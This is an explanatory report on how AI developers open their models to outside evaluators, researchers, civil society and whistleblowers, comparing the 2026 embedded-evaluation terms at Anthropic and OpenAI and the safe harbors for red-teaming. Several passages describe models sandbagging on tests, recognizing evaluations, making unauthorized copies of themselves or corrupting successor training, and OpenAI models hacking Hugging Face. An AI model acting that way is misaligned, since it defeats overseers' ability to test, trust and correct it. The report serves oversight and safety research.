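# How AI developers can involve researchers, civil society, whistleblowers and users in reducing risk

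## What are AI developers being asked to do, and why?

AI developers, the companies and other organizations that build AI models and systems, test their products before release. Since 2023, governments, academics and campaign groups have pressed them not to rely on their own testing alone. Under the proposals, independent researchers would get access to the systems and some legal protection while they test them. Civil society organizations (non-profit groups independent of government and business, such as rights or consumer groups) would get a say, along with the wider public, in how companies build and check the systems. Users would get complaint channels that lead to an answer, and employees would be able to report a danger without losing their jobs. If these practices reduce risk, they do so mostly because someone outside the company's management spots a fault and the company repairs it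 before it hurts more people.

### One list of requests

*AI as a Public Good* (2024), from the Forum on Information and Democracy, combines all four strands. Eleven civil society and academic organizations founded the Forum, which turns the principles of an international partnership of 52 states into policy proposals. In September 2023 it convened fourteen experts, with the Brazilian law professor Laura Schertel Mendes and the Berkeley scientist Jonathan Stray as co-chairs. A team of rapporteurs consulted more than 150 people and wrote the text. They did not seek unanimity, and the fourteen experts never formally approved the result, so it is better read as a widely consulted proposal than as an expert consensus. The report focuses on the "information space", meaning news, social media feeds, chatbots and the like, rather than on AI risk in general. The harms it addresses are mainly disinformation,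 discrimination and loss of privacy.

The Forum first asks companies to let researchers, civil society and affected communities help decide what goes into training data, how human labelers rate a model's answers, and how red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for harmful behavior or weaknesses) works. Companies should fund this participation, sustain it and give it real influence; otherwise, the rapporteurs warn, it turns into a "checkbox exercise". They also want red teams to work in many languages besides English and many cultural settings outside the West, and companies to publish the guidelines those teams follow.

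Other requests apply once a product is on the market:

- notice and action, a procedure by which anyone can report harmful content and the company must assess and answer the report;
- a complaint mechanism for people whose rights an output has violated;
- cooperation with trusted flaggers, expert organizations whose reports a company handles with priority;
- red-teaming that continues after release.

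The Forum also proposes a public portal where anyone can read the complaints about a system, along with a yearly account of what the company did about them. This would provide the record needed to judge whether complaints achieve anything. For employees, it recommends an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and sends them immediately to top management. Its boldest proposal is to seat members of the public on company boards, or to create an outside council that could overturn company decisions.

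The Forum asks states to mandate much of this, since it does not expect companies to do all of it unprompted. It also asks states to provide what a company cannot credibly provide for itself: an ombudsman for unresolved complaints, access to AI systems' data for researchers vetted by an independent body, and legal protection for whistleblowers, the current or former workers who report wrongdoing or danger. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this of online platforms. They must let users report illegal content, and the largest must also give vetted researchers access to data. The Forum argues that makers of generative AI should have similar duties.

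### What governments have asked for

Official texts recommend many of the practices on this list, but they focus more on testing and security and include fewer measures for the public. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before that year's international AI safety summit in Britain, sets out practices for the most advanced developers but explicitly does not mandate any combination of them. The practices include testing by independent evaluators before a model's release, a public process for receiving reports of flaws, and a legal safe harbor for security researchers, which is a promise not to sue or ban them for testing in good faith. It also suggests drawing on the "lived experience of impacted communities" and not refusing researchers access because they have criticized the company or are likely to.

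The same month, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published its voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code calls for independent external testing and encourages companies to help users and third parties find and report weaknesses, for example by offering bounties. It also asks developers to share information on risks with civil society and academia, as long as intellectual property is protected. It has no provision for whistleblowers, but it calls for a "robust insider threat detection program". Companies need one because a single disloyal engineer could steal a model. But this monitoring can also frighten an engineer who wants to warn a regulator, and the code gives no guidance on telling a thief from a whistleblower.

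In the EU, a binding law backs the requests. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, with extra duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July 2025, gives those providers a recognized way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the chapter requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the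 list.

This agreement shows that one set of ideas has spread widely among people who work on AI policy, but none of the texts contains a test of whether the ideas work. The people involved also overlap. The Forum's rapporteurs interviewed Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who later chaired two of the working groups behind the EU's safety chapter.

### The reasoning

The case for involving outsiders starts from two facts about developers. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else does, including what went into the training data, how the internal tests turned out and what people use the model for. It also makes money by releasing the model. Either fact alone would be less worrying, but together they mean that the developer has a financial interest in its own judgments about the model and outsiders cannot easily check them. The UK government describes a "large information asymmetry"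 between those who build frontier systems and those who oversee or use them. The Forum puts more weight on the motive, and argues that weak oversight lets companies place growth and shareholder value ahead of safety.

People inside the industry have made a similar case. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), including Google DeepMind staff, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, each other and independent experts. One of their reasons is deterrence. If a developer has to report its safety test results, and outsiders can check its claims, it has less to gain from cutting corners to ship sooner. This benefit does not depend on outsiders finding a fault, which makes it hard to measure.

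The other reason to involve these groups is that they see different things. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives parents the wrong dose of a children's painkiller when they ask in Portuguese. A parent who notices has seen only one wrong answer. A patients' association that hears from forty parents can see that the problem occurs only in Portuguese. A researcher can ask the model the question five hundred times and measure how often it gets the dose wrong. Perhaps only an employee knows that the company's testers found the problem in March and that a manager decided to release the chatbot anyway, which outsiders could not have discovered however skilled they were.

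There is some support for each part of this. The UK government notes that people often discover a system's abilities and limits only after release, when millions are already using it, and that users have repeatedly found ways around language models' safeguards even as developers kept patching them. The Forum explains why a company might miss a fault that a particular community would spot quickly. If the people who flagged the posts in a moderation system's training data came mostly from a few cultures, the system may censor other groups' ordinary speech and fail to catch abuse directed at them. An engineering team from those same cultures would have trouble seeing either error.

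### The worries on the other side

Supporters of openness concede several of developers' reasons for hesitating. The Forum accepts that companies often have legitimate grounds for withholding source code, such as trade secrets, so it proposes an "accountability sandbox", a test environment where outsiders can feed data into a system and study the output without seeing the code. Security is a harder problem. An evaluator who downloads a model to an outside computer creates another place from which somebody can steal it, so the UK government suggests access through an interface unless security is good enough. This limits testing, because a tester who cannot alter a model or switch off its safeguards will learn less about what a thief could do with it.

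Publishing a flaw can also create risk. In ordinary software, a researcher typically tells the company first and the public later, and the publication deadline gives the company a reason to act quickly. This works because the company can usually write a patch. The UK government observes that with AI models, it can be unclear how to fix a flaw. Publishing a flaw that no one yet knows how to fix may mostly help attackers.

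Reporting channels also take money and staff time. Somebody has to read the reports, and many will be mistaken, trivial or malicious. The UK government says it is especially hard to define in advance what counts as a flaw in a model, so a company cannot filter reports by a simple rule. A badly staffed channel may even do harm if staff miss a serious warning among many complaints about tone. The burden will be greater for small developers than for large ones, and also for civil society groups, which often do this work unpaid. That is why the Forum repeatedly raises the question of payment.

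The last worry is that outside testing delays releases. The UK government expects testing to take longer as models become riskier or harder to evaluate. In the meantime, people go without a useful product and a less careful competitor may get ahead. The other objections are mostly about how to arrange access, and better arrangements can reduce them, but people disagree about delay because they hold different values and estimate the risks differently. Those who think most releases are harmless will be less willing to delay all of them for the sake of a few than those who think a single bad release could be disastrous.

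### How a report turns into less harm

Even a perfect report does nothing by itself. For it to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. That person reports it.
3. The report reaches a person with the authority to change the product or stop a release, and that person takes it seriously.
4. The company acts.
5. The fix works.

The chance that a fault ends in a working fix is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The table applies this to the painkiller example, using only made-up numbers. The two columns differ only in that, in the right-hand one, reports go to an inbox that almost nobody with authority reads.

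| Step | Working channel | Neglected inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| That person reports it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A person with authority hears it | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| The company acts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The fix works | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All five | about 0.20 | about 0.013 |

With a working channel, the company fixes only about one such fault in five, even though no single step looks bad. With the neglected inbox, it fixes about one in eighty, although only one of the five steps is worse.

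Recruiting more people to report faults helps less than one might expect. Suppose that ten parents run into the fault instead of one, and that each independently has the same 45% chance of noticing and reporting it (0.90 × 0.50). The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or more than 99%. But all the reports go to the same inbox. If the chance that anyone with authority reads them stays at 5%, the chance of a working fix rises only from 1.3% to 2.8%. Extra reporters improve the odds at the first two steps but not at the other three. A company could therefore run a large and busy reporting program in good faith and get almost no benefit from it.

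In real cases, the steps can affect each other. A hundred matching complaints, for example, may force a manager to pay attention where one would not. People can also bypass the company and report to a regulator or a newspaper, which can then put pressure on the board. Still, the arithmetic explains why several of the Forum's requests concern what happens after a report arrives: the direct line to top management, the duty to answer, and the published account of what the company did.

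It also suggests sorting the evidence about these practices into three levels. The lowest is evidence that people use the channel, as when researchers apply for access, users file complaints or employees call the hotline. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rise in complaints can mean a worse product or a better complaint form, and a hotline that gets no calls can mean that all is well or that the staff are afraid. The next level is evidence that the company changed something because of what it heard, for instance by delaying a release, retraining a model or rewriting a policy. The cause is hard to establish, since companies change their products all the time and may credit outsiders for decisions already made. The highest level is evidence that harm fell. Showing this requires measuring the harm itself, before and after the change or with and without it, and ruling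 out other explanations. A company can succeed at the first two levels and fail at this one. For example, it might block the painkiller question as parents reported it, while the same wrong dose still turns up when a parent words the question differently.

Expert opinion falls outside these levels, though advocates may be tempted to substitute it for them. In the most relevant survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would do so. The range was 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information,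 and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protections.

These are high numbers, and they come from people who know the field. But only 7.9% of the respondents, about six people, worked in industry, where people are probably more likely to have seen how a company handles a report. The ratings are also based on the assumption that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well and that competent regulators supervise it. They therefore don't account for companies that neglect the reports they receive. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

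## What access do outside evaluators get inside AI companies?

Independent evaluators are people or organizations outside an AI developer that test its models or review its safety claims. What they can find out depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Until recently, developers often gave them access only to a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their offices, with access to some of the systems and records that the companies' own researchers use. The agreements differ considerably in how much the evaluators may see and how much of it they may publish.

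### From the public product to the company's files

Anyone can test a model that is already on the market. An evaluator can ask it thousands of questions, or give it long tasks and record which ones it completes. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, does some of its testing this way. Such tests can prove that a model has a fault, but they are much worse at proving that it has none or explaining a fault's cause, because the tester sees only finished answers that have passed through the company's filters.

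The next level is extra access before release, often to versions the public will never get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through its development, and versions with fewer safeguards. Fewer safeguards let a tester see how much help the model could give an attacker who got past its refusals. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Scheming research*. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage, and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

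A third level of access covers the model's reasoning. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and companies often keep the raw version from the public. A model that does badly on a test of hacking ability may lack the ability, or it may have recognized the test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The answers could look identical in both cases, but the reasoning might reveal the sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes tests of good behavior hard to interpret for the same reason. A paper listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access to what happens inside the model. Even the raw reasoning is only partial evidence, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

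With employee-like access, evaluators can also use internal tools, read documents and question people, much as the company's own safety staff can. They can examine how the company trained the model, how staff use it and what staff knew when they made a decision. Companies reached this level of access gradually. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic shared some internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

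A case from 2026 shows that reading a company's private reports can tell evaluators things that testing its public models cannot. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models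 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Why Apollo Research wants to start earlier

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late.

- Companies use their models internally, often long before release. A model that worked against its developer could do harm in that period, for example by setting up an unauthorized copy of itself or corrupting the training of its successor.
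- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who has only the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.
- Models can increasingly recognize tests, so good behavior in a test just before release is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

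This argument is persuasive for the danger Apollo mostly studies, a model that acts against its developer. It is less persuasive for misuse by customers, because they get the finished product and that is therefore the right thing to test. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

Starting earlier also takes a lot of time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment of this kind at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews to study one main question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. An evaluator with the same team and ten questions would have to answer most of them badly.

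### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The current arrangements go back to September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same access.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

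Evaluators use the company's equipment partly for security, since thieves may also target their own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Working on the company's machines reduces this danger, but the company could then in principle watch what the evaluators look at.

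OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Two of them published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's first assessment at Anthropic, taken from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

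| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior |
| Length | About 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
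| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

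Under the rule about talks with employees, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo's team of six has to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement, called an attestation. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo may then tell readers that it did and explain how that limits the conclusions (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also makes evidence that the company has already put in writing the easiest to publish.

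METR will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results. METR chooses its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, training records and the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring produced. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of the monitoring itself.

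Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of its findings, but they go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check than the other three arrangements do.

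### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks in OpenAI's offices, starting in early December, to check the company's own evaluations. It wants to know whether those evaluations would detect deception in a model if it were present.

For this, Transluce's staff get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a small incentive to grant requests.

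Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a place to work. Each team member also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use its right of approval to keep out a tough critic.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but its members come from the Foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, only two of the Foundation's 11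 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The committee's independence in a dispute will depend largely on which directors serve on it.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that the company's engineers use every day but customers can't buy, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public. Yet the danger from models in internal use is one of Apollo's main reasons for embedding evaluators, so the public report will leave out the results on this point that readers most need.

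The unredacted copy partly makes up for this by getting the findings to people with authority over safety, which many reports fail to do. But the copy is private, so if the committee does nothing, outsiders may never learn that there was something to act on.

### How much can a company cut?

Evaluators had weaker rights a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing quotes contracts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing their work. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything evaluators created or discovered by using them, as confidential. OpenAI approved several publications, including reports by METR and Apollo, but evaluators with unwelcome results needed its permission too.

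Under the 2026 terms, the company removes specific information and the evaluator can disclose that it did so. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. In the November assessment, however, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

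According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Readers were given these estimates but can't examine most of the best evidence, so those who doubt METR's judgment can't use that evidence to form their own.

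Anthropic has a better reason than embarrassment for withholding information. If the risk is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up could make it worse. But the same reason covers much of what an evaluator would want to show, and the company decides how far to apply it.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added, referring to the employees' messaging tool. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an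 approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

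The critics are right that OpenAI fell short of its promise, and OpenAI's reply is mostly about what it may do later. It is less clear whether the narrower program is bad for safety. An evaluator who can examine one training run and set priorities within it may produce a more useful report than one who can examine anything but has only six weeks. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI fell short, but welcomes the program and calls the partners credible.

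The restrictions on conversation are harder to defend on these grounds. Evaluators learn about their blind spots through interviews, as Von Arx said. Employees are less likely to volunteer something awkward if they must first get on a list or if the company knows they are talking. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make their colleagues even warier, as the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

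### Pledges, standards and the other developers

Governments have so far added little to these contracts. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and says companies pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The word "pledged" suggests that this is voluntary rather than a legal duty. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, criticized the White House approach as self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). The EU's code of practice, by contrast, has a binding law behind it.

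The Accord also seems to require much less than employee-like access. OpenAI presents its November program as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If it does, a company can meet those commitments with short pilots on subjects it has agreed to, carried out by people it has approved.

Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the restrictions under which different reports were written. AEF-1 can't force a company to grant access, but an evaluator could cite it when refusing poor terms.

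Apollo has two main principles for embedded work. One is access equivalent to an employee's, which it didn't get at OpenAI. The other is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI agreed to that, and Apollo treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Insisting on this right is sensible when full access isn't available, because readers who know what Apollo couldn't check won't assume that it checked and found no problems.

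Google and Meta have also let evaluators see more than their public products. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. This goes well beyond testing a finished model, but stops short of placing evaluators inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically rather than tie it to model releases.

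xAI did not take part, although the chapter of the EU's code that it signed calls for outside evaluators.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who owned shares would lose money by publishing a damaging report.

Whether AI companies should pay their evaluators is harder to settle. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it does use large amounts of free computing credit from developers. It can afford to refuse the money because it has donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Most organizations that might do this work lack such backing. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline. It argues that the field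 needs stable funding and says that payment never depends on the results.

Even an unpaid evaluator may want further access from the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but have not finalized the details. Any evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid a quarrel, though nothing suggests that Transluce will go easy on OpenAI, and it has been unusually open about its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the broader objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with banks does not hold here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

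Outside evaluators can have close commercial ties to AI companies, as Goodfire does. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but it would be odd to call the firm a detached judge of a company that recently considered buying it.

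Staff also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. According to Korbak and colleagues, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been a founding member of Apollo Research, and another had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it. The usual protection is a cooling-off period, a set time during which a person can't move between an evaluator and a company, or can't assess a former employer. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

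Such rules do little about friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research center as METR. Gyges argues that if METR were held to accountants' standards, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. But those standards assume that a company can find another qualified auditor, and people who understand how to test the most advanced models are much scarcer. A strict ban on social ties might leave evaluators who are independent but unable to do the job. For now, it is probably better to disclose the ties and have several evaluators with different funders and friends assess the same company.

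### Turning access into evidence

Days after the companies made their promises, the Washington research institute Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which addresses how to make sure that the results of this access are useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company, find nothing and leave everyone unsure what that means.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in one of every thousand tasks that employees give it. An evaluator who reads 500 randomly chosen records, and recognizes misbehavior every time, has only about a 39% chance of seeing even one case (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 3,000 records, the chance is about 95%. An evaluator could report "We had full access and found no misbehavior" after either search, so readers need to know how many records the evaluator read, who chose them and how likely the evaluator was to recognize misbehavior.

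OpenAI has written that a claim about a model's capabilities is only as strong as the effort to draw them out. A test of safeguards should likewise use the strongest credible attack, and evaluators should report their strategy, budget and harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5's hacking skills, the choice of harness could materially change the result. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access.

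Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. Auditors check precise claims against the facts, and Cotra considers AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems too vague for that. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work, and outside scientists could draw their own conclusions. Readers could also see when evaluators had done a poor or overly friendly job, which they couldn't if only the verdict were published.

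This is the better model for a young field, but Cotra wants developers to learn from one another's evidence, which is what Anthropic said its redactions were meant to prevent. The conflict is probably worst for a subject like METR's, since it is hard to show how fast a company's research is moving without revealing something about its methods. A report on whether a company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model should give competitors less help in building stronger models, though it may help someone trying to evade the monitoring. OpenAI's evaluators are mostly studying subjects like monitoring, so their reports should show whether a company will allow more evidence to be published when the commercial stakes are lower.

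## How can researchers without a contract test AI systems and report flaws?

Many of the people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They are academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists who use ordinary accounts. Unlike the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, they can usually publish their findings without first letting the company remove parts of them. But the company can close their accounts, and its terms of service often forbid what a safety test requires.

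### Tests that break the rules

To test whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for some. Usage policies generally forbid such requests, because a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone who wants the hate speech. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Researchers who went ahead risked a ban or, at worst, a lawsuit.

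The bans did happen. Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did it most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had reported that its images plagiarized existing work, without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. (Southen is one of the paper's co-authors.)

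There is less evidence on lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer system without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical locks on copyrighted material. Companies have used both laws against security researchers. The closest AI example in the paper is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit from the New York Times. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. The Times can afford lawyers, but the case might well discourage a doctoral student from doing similar research.

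Nobody knows how much research these fears prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this left out anyone too worried to start. The people they spoke to described testing milder problems than they would have liked and sharing results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

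### Protection from lawsuits and from bans

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company agrees not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company also treats the testing as authorized, waives the terms of service that would forbid it, and speaks up for the researcher if somebody else sues. In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has listed, leaves other people's data alone, reports flaws promptly, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

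This promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or a third party could still take legal action. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges over good-faith security research, but CyberScoop reported that supporters of AI research are still trying to build similar protection for people who study a model's unintended behavior. Some images are illegal to generate or possess whatever the purpose, and only governments can make exceptions for testers.

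A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so the second promise is a technical safe harbor. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, to give suspended researchers a transparent appeal, and to restore their access if it made a mistake. Alternatively, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and issue them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Neither arrangement lets researchers inspect the model's internals or the company's files.

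Both promises depend on who decides what "good faith" means. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher whose results would embarrass a company has little reason to rely on protection that the company can withdraw by questioning the researcher's motives.

### How far companies have gone

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the safe harbor's boundaries remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

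The most systematic evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, though only 8% of model providers lacked one. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two-thirds of those 48 policies contained some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. Together, these figures imply that only about one company in five promised researchers any legal protection.

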